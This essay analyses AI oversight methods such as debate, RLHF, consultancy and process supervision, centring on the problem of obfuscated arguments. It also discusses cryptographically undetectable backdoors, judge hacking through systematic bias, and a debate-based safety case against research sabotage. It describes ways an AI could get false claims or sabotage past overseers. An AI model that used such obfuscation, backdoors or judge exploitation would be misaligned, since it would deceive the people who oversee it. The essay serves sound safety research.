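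But the fitting procedure in this proof takes exponential time. Under two cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues proved that for programs of reasonable size (formally, polynomial-size circuits), no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Their attacker starts with a program whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, removes the part of the key that determines the answer on the trigger, and writes in the opposite answer. The attacker then scrambles the program using indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it infeasible to tell which of two programs was scrambled if they are the same size and behave identically. The defender can read the scrambled code but has no feasible way to tell whether the answer on the trigger is the original one.

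For simpler kinds of program, checking how the program reaches an answer can be much faster than learning what the answer should be. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Suppose the trees have 1,000 branches and the altered tree differs from the normal one on at most one input in a trillion. The trigger must then follow a branch of at least 20 questions in one of the two trees, because if both branches were shorter, the trees would differ on too many inputs. Less than 0.1% of random inputs reach a branch that long, so the defender can count the questions and flag the input if there are 20 or more.

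A fault can also leave every part looking ordinary. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula and an altered version of it that both take a row of on/off switches as input. With 31 switches, the two disagree on just one setting out of more than two billion. But at every step of the altered formula, each possible combination of that step's inputs comes up at least one time in eight, so no step does anything unusual on the setting where the formulas disagree. Rewriting the altered formula in an equivalent form exposes the fault, because one part then responds only when the first 30 switches are all on. The right way to rewrite the formula is easy to find in this example, but nobody has a general method for large networks.

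Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because a trained model might similarly cooperate in training and misbehave later on rare inputs. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but find it much more plausible that it would produce a network scrambled in a looser sense. The comparison is imperfect because their attacker has to make a random trigger work, while a misbehaving model doesn't. The impossibility result therefore shows only that full access to a network doesn't guarantee that overseers can detect its faults. They may still be able to detect faults in real networks.

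Developers also have information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and a full record of training. In the cryptographic construction, anyone with the original key could compute the right answer on the trigger and spot the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues hope that training records might help in a similar way with a real model. Such records might show how a model learned to make obfuscated arguments, but developers couldn't use them to find the false leaf if nothing in training had established which claim was false.

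## How the six methods fare on the same flawed argument

Suppose an AI defends the false claim F with the 1,024-leaf argument, and nobody knows which leaf is false. The table compares how each method handles this argument.

| Method | Who chooses the argument's structure | Who gains by finding the flaw | If nobody finds it | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | the debaters | the opponent | F stands under the 2019 rules; in prover-estimator debate, the prover earns nothing on average | two AIs, and many repeated debates if the argument is fragile | accepting wrong answers (2019 rules); losing right but fragile ones (prover-estimator) |
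| Amplification | a person or an imitator; in versions with rewards, the model | nobody | the team passes F up as true | a whole tree of subquestions, spread over training | accepting wrong answers |
| Consultancy | the adviser | only the judge | the judge probably accepts F | one AI and the judge's time | accepting wrong answers |
| RLHF and RLAIF | the model | nobody, unless developers add a critic | training reinforces the argument | ratings of whole answers | accepting wrong answers |
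| Process supervision | the model | the raters, whose job is to mark mistakes | training reinforces the argument | writing out and reading every step | rejecting right answers with long arguments |
| Interpretability | irrelevant if the overseer can read the AI's belief about F | the investigator | that belief decides, if the reading is reliable | access to the network and tools that can read beliefs | accepting wrong answers if the tool misleads; rejecting sound networks if the overseer demands proof |

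In debate, consultancy, RLHF and process supervision, the AI being judged presents its own argument. Of these methods, only debate normally trains a second AI to attack that argument, and the second AI can't find the flaw if the argument is obfuscated. A rater who reads every step will reach the false one, but may not be able to tell the real mistake from false alarms.

Judges who rate whole solutions err mostly by accepting wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues sorted the errors in 20 combinations of task, models and format, and wrong acceptances made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of them. The errors were more evenly balanced for the weakest pair of models, where invented objections made up 45% of the critic's mistakes.

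Process supervision can also accept work that it should reject. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines AI solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as finding a number by repeatedly halving an interval when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. None of the steps is wrong, so a step checker finds no errors. When researchers used such a checker to look for shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one.

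### The comparative defence

Barnes told Filan that the assurances people get about debate will probably sound more like "we can't do any better" than "we should trust this". Debate first appealed to Barnes as a reasonable picture of the best anyone could expect. If people don't even slightly favour the truth when two equally matched AIs argue, it is hard to see what else would work.

That thought can be developed into a defence of debate against the problem of obfuscated arguments:

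1. One flaw among many is hard to find because the overseer can make only a limited number of checks, which has nothing to do with debate.
2. A judge who reasons perfectly loses nothing by hearing an opponent, so debate can't do worse than consultancy.
3. Obfuscated arguments take away the extra reach that debate promised, but they don't push it below the alternatives.

If all three premises hold, obfuscated arguments are no reason to prefer another method.

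### The overseer's budget

The first premise is true of the search itself, because a judge who checks 20 of 1,024 leaves has the same chance of finding the false one whoever wrote the argument. Barnes and Christiano never presented the problem as unique to debate, and in their original announcement they called it a possible "important quantitative limitation" for amplification too.

But an overseer doesn't always have to search for the flaw. A proof checker rejects the argument without such a search, and an overseer who could reliably read the AI's belief about F wouldn't need the argument. These exceptions are narrow at present, because few questions allow a formal proof and nobody can yet verify that a reading of the AI's belief is correct.

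The premise also doesn't specify how often obfuscated arguments occur under each method. Suppose spot checks miss the flaw 98% of the time under every method, but such arguments occur on 1% of questions in amplification and 20% in debate. The overseer would then accept wrong answers to about 1% of questions with amplification and about 20% with debate. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

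### A judge who can ignore the opponent

The second premise relies on the point that a perfect reasoner gives weight to an objection only if a bad argument is more likely to draw it than a good one. It therefore ignores a critic who objects to everything, and reaches the same verdict it would have reached without the critic. If the critic is sometimes informative, its verdicts improve.

This assumes that a debate contains everything the judge would have heard in consultancy, plus the opponent's arguments. But the advocate may argue differently when it expects a reply, perhaps dropping a true point that is easy to attack. The opponent also takes up some of the judge's time, so if the number of words is fixed, even a perfect judge could learn less from a debate than from a longer talk with one adviser.

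Imperfect judges can lose much more. Suppose an adviser is right on 90% of questions and the judge accepts every answer, so the judge is right 90% of the time. Then suppose a critic objects to every answer, and the judge gives in to one objection in five, whether or not the answer is right. The judge now accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects only 20% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 74%.

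Something like this happened in several of the experiments. Carro and colleagues' smallest AI judge gave about a third fewer correct verdicts after reading debates than before, and Kenton and colleagues found that the critic easily swayed a weakened judge. Human judges have mostly done better with debate than with consultancy, so the premise is a reasonable guess about people, but it is unsafe to assume for weak AI judges. Developers could test their judge on questions with known answers and leave out the opponent if it makes the verdicts less accurate, though the test would reveal little about obfuscated arguments unless it included some.

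### What is left of debate's extra reach

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that researchers want recursive debate for answers that would be too long to write out in a form humans could check. The judge then relies on the opposing debater to choose the part of the argument that matters.

How much of this holds depends on whether the opponent can see the flaws and how robust the argument is. The table compares two arguments for a false claim, each split into subclaims over ten levels. In the fragile argument, each claim needs both of its two subclaims, and only one leaf is false. In the robust argument, each claim needs only two of its three subclaims. The figures show how many paths a judge must follow to have a 95% chance of reaching a false leaf.

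| Argument | Leaves | Debate, if the critic can see the flaws | Debate, if nobody can see them | One adviser, with the judge choosing paths at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 1,024 | 1 | about 3,070 | about 3,070 |
| Robust | 59,049 | 1 | about 170 | about 170 |

The robust argument takes fewer paths because it can't be wrong in just one place. Any two of a claim's three subclaims are enough to establish it, so if the claim is false, at least two of them must be false. A random choice therefore picks a false subclaim at least two times out of three, and ten such choices in a row lead to a false leaf with a probability of at least (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 58.

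Li and colleagues' newer debate protocol follows the same pattern. If the advocate answers wrongly, the protocol catches the mistake with probability 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels and ρ is roughly the number of separate groups of subclaims that could each overturn the claim above them. ρ is 2 for the fragile argument and 1.5 for the robust one, so the chances of catching the mistake are 1 in 1,024 and about 1 in 58. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which allowing more sensitive arguments requires more computation to verify them.

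So the third premise seems right about verification. Debate is far more efficient than questioning a single adviser when the critic can see the flaws. If no one can see them, the critic's choice of path is no better than chance, so the judge could do without a critic. Debate then works only as well as the alternatives and takes more resources to run. Prover-estimator debate still improves the incentives, because an advocate can't expect to gain from obfuscation, but it needs very many debates to reward a fragile honest argument.

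### Reasons to think debate is special

Debate may still produce more obfuscated arguments than other methods. When two debaters defend incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, and training rewards its defender for winning. This pushes that debater towards arguments that the opponent can't refute. Amplification by imitation doesn't create this pressure, and under RLHF a model that knows the right answer can simply give it.

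The debater also decides how to split its claim, and can choose subclaims that nobody can settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the resulting imbalance in earlier recursive debates, where a dishonest debater could use a strategy that took little computation but forced its honest opponent to solve an intractable problem. Consultancy has no opponent who could be put in that position.

However, consultancy and RLHF also reward approval and let the AI organise its own argument. So does amplification, once developers replace imitation with rewards. Debate probably has these features in the strongest form because it always has someone defending a wrong answer.

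Recursive debate was meant to check arguments too large to read, and nobody proposed plain RLHF for that purpose. Obfuscated arguments therefore undermine the main reason for choosing debate, even where another method would do no better.

### Ngo's reply to the negative results

Richard Ngo answered Barnes and Christiano in a January 2021 post, where he called debate probably the most exciting direction in safety research. He thought the physics questions were unusually hard because they are deliberately counterintuitive and sometimes confuse even physics PhDs, and because someone who can solve one in one way often can't evaluate a different solution. He therefore considered confusing debates about them weak evidence about subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. Ngo suggested that experts might learn to refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks of practice with everyday physics.

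That suggestion is worth testing. But obfuscated arguments are possible because a person can know the right answer and still be unable to evaluate an argument for a different one, so Ngo's observation helps explain the problem at least as much as it gives a reason to dismiss it. Practice may only move the difficulty to harder questions, and overseers will want to use debate on questions near the limit of what the AIs know.

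Ngo also pointed out that the debaters couldn't make empirical predictions. In Ngo's rough history, people argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics, then began to test predictions, and the scientific and industrial revolutions soon followed. Predictions are probably the strongest part of the reply, because a failed prediction can refute a conclusion even if no one finds the flaw in the argument for it.

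Ngo expected this to help especially with safety, because harmful actions have consequences that people can check. But some of those consequences come too late. The legislators who passed Robert Moses's laws could have waited to see what the crucial phrases did, but by then Moses would have had the power.

Lastly, Ngo argued that Barnes and Christiano expected too much. They wanted a method that could extract everything a model knows, but even cooperative people can't put all their knowledge into words. Researchers already knew that debate fails on some cryptographic problems, so the important question is how many important problems are like those. Ngo thought that reliable access to part of a model's knowledge would be useful, and that preventing a catastrophe requires learning only enough of the truth to notice one coming.

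This is a fair point about usefulness, but the overseer has to know which answers are reliable, and can't tell when one rests on a long, fragile argument.

### A search that breaks any rater

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, raised a broader objection in the discussion of Ngo's post. He considered an AI that writes one sentence at a time, which a person rates from 1 to 100. Even if the AI wants only a high rating for its current sentence and plans no further ahead, to score higher than people do it must search harder than they do for high ratings. Human judgement evolved to cope with persuasion by other humans, and Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently strong search to break it.

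In the argument, a rating is the sum of a sentence's true value and an error, so choosing the highest-rated sentence favours both high values and large upward errors. If value and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a sentence rated 3 points above average has an expected true value 1.5 points above average. If the error has ten times the variance of the value, a sentence rated 11 points above average has an expected true value only 1 point above average.

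In both cases, choosing by rating still does some good. But the ratings have much larger errors for some kinds of sentence than for others, and a wider search is more likely to find the sentences with large errors. Yudkowsky compared this to an early search engine that ranks pages by how often they contain the word "omelet". This finds recipes until advertisers write pages that just repeat the word.

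Ngo agreed with all of this but hoped debate would raise the complexity of arguments people can reliably judge. In this view, debate would still eventually fail, but perhaps only after it had helped researchers find a better method. Ngo had no strong view on whether that hope was justified.

Yudkowsky's objection applies to every method that rewards an AI for someone's approval, so it gives no reason to prefer another of them to debate. It also describes a different failure from obfuscation. Yudkowsky's rater makes a mistake, whereas the judge of the 1,024-leaf argument can assess any given leaf correctly and still miss the false one.

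The remedies differ accordingly. Barnes suggested to Filan that developers could ban certain kinds of rhetoric, appoint monitors to watch for suspicious tactics, and avoid pushing the AIs to find the most persuasive argument possible. Banning rhetoric would do little against obfuscated arguments, because their steps can be plain and unemotional. Pushing the AIs less hard to persuade might make such arguments rarer, but wouldn't help anyone find the flaw in one.

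### Judges with the same blind spot

One form of the rater problem is systematic error, which a judge makes every time the same kind of claim comes up. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. Carro and colleagues tested some of that paper's ideas for preventing this.

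Random errors are much less dangerous than systematic ones. If a judge misjudges each claim 10% of the time at random, a majority of nine independent votes is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases. Extra votes don't help if the judge always misjudges the same 10% of claims, and a debater that knows this weakness can steer the debate towards it.

One reader of the work on prover-estimator debate gave an example in which people always find claims with a negative tone improbable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it can choose their tone. The estimator must then either disagree with the human judge or give inconsistent probabilities, and it loses points either way. A reply in the same discussion mentioned that people like to believe new safety schemes will work, a bias that matters for safety research.

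Unlike obfuscation, systematic error needs only one misjudged claim, so the argument can be short. Both debaters may also know exactly where the weak point is, but pointing to it doesn't help if the judge sees nothing wrong. Unlimited checks would expose an obfuscated argument but wouldn't correct a systematic error.

Adding judges helps only if their mistakes differ. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one small AI judge was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a jury of three and 48.2% as a jury of five. Stronger judges were less biased, but even the strongest changed their verdicts 12–15% of the time when the two answers swapped places, compared with 32% for the small judge.

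Carro and colleagues found some benefit from using varied judges. After a debate, they had panels of seven AI judges discuss the question. Almost half of each panel started with the opposite belief from the rest. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels that mixed models and personas. On panels of a single model, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped.

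A diverse jury would help little against the 1,024-leaf argument, since every member would correctly approve almost every leaf. Ten judges who each checked 20 different leaves would find the false one about 20% of the time, but one judge with ten times as long to check would do equally well.

### Better than a baseline, or good enough

Debate succeeds under the comparative defence's relative standard if it makes fewer errors than the alternatives. Barnes has asked for an absolute standard that requires judges to reach the right answer with very high reliability.

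Results can look different by these two standards. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), debate clearly beat consultancy, but human judges were right only about 70% of the time. Carro and colleagues found that people who felt more confident after a debate were more often right, but even among the most confident 28% of judgements, one in four was wrong.

The absolute standard also changes how experiments should be designed. A study designed to detect a small gain over a baseline needs many debates, so each one has to use few resources. Barnes worried that this leads researchers towards shallow questions, where long arguments have little room to develop. With a high standard, even a small study can be informative. If a method were right 99% of the time, there would be less than a 2% chance of two or more errors in 20 debates, so two errors would be strong evidence that the method is less accurate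 than that.

Confirming high reliability is harder. It takes about 300 debates without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. A clean result would also mean little if none of the questions allowed an obfuscated argument. This is one reason Barnes's correspondents thought later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open task creating a dataset on which a dishonest debater could successfully use obfuscated arguments.

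A trained model can be highly reliable even if some verdicts in training were wrong. Kenton and colleagues tested a weakened judge and found signs that accuracy depends more on how quickly a judge's reliability declines than on how high it is, although a less reliable judge slowed learning. The absolute standard therefore applies to how often the finished system is wrong when people rely on it.

### What a safety case needs

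A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving outlined one for debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and starts again from a clean state. Their main concern is that it might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

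Their argument has four parts:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small, known fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a fixed limit while the agent is in use.
4. With so few errors, the agent can't do unacceptable damage.

Whether an oversight method is safe depends on its absolute error rate. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and needs 50 bad ones to sabotage the research. If a method misses bad actions amounting to 4% of the total, the agent can take 400 of them undetected. A method with a 2% error rate reduces that to 200. The second method is better, but neither is safe, because the error rate has to be below 0.5% to prevent sabotage.

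Buhl and colleagues deliberately make this calculation strict. Because they can't tell where the judge's mistakes will fall, they assume every error does as much harm as possible. That leaves little room for obfuscated arguments. If only 1% of the agent's actions were bad ones defended by such arguments, and 98% of those passed, the agent could take 98 bad actions in every 10,000, even if oversight worked perfectly on everything else.

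The sketch includes a stricter check of the finished paper, which has to pass a series of debates. Repetition protects well against random mistakes by the judge but poorly against a flaw that nobody can locate. If a hundred debates each reached a random leaf of the 1,024-leaf argument, the chance that at least one would reach the false leaf is only about 9%.

One of the sketch's key assumptions is therefore that there are no winning obfuscated arguments. Another is that human judgements are reliable enough, which covers systematic error. A third is that the AI doesn't deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward. Buhl and colleagues hoped that prover-estimator debate would make the first assumption hold, though the protocol gives no answer when an argument is too fragile. They warn that it won't be very useful if this happens often.

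They also limit the case to settings where a few mistakes can't do much harm, and conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Comparing debate with RLHF or consultancy couldn't strengthen the argument, because a higher error rate in those methods doesn't lower debate's.

Someone who has already decided to use an AI for a task, and only has to choose how to oversee it, can use the relative standard. It then matters a great deal whether the alternatives to debate also suffer from obfuscated arguments. Someone who hasn't decided yet can also leave the task to people, accept only answers that come with a formal proof, or restrict what the AI can do.
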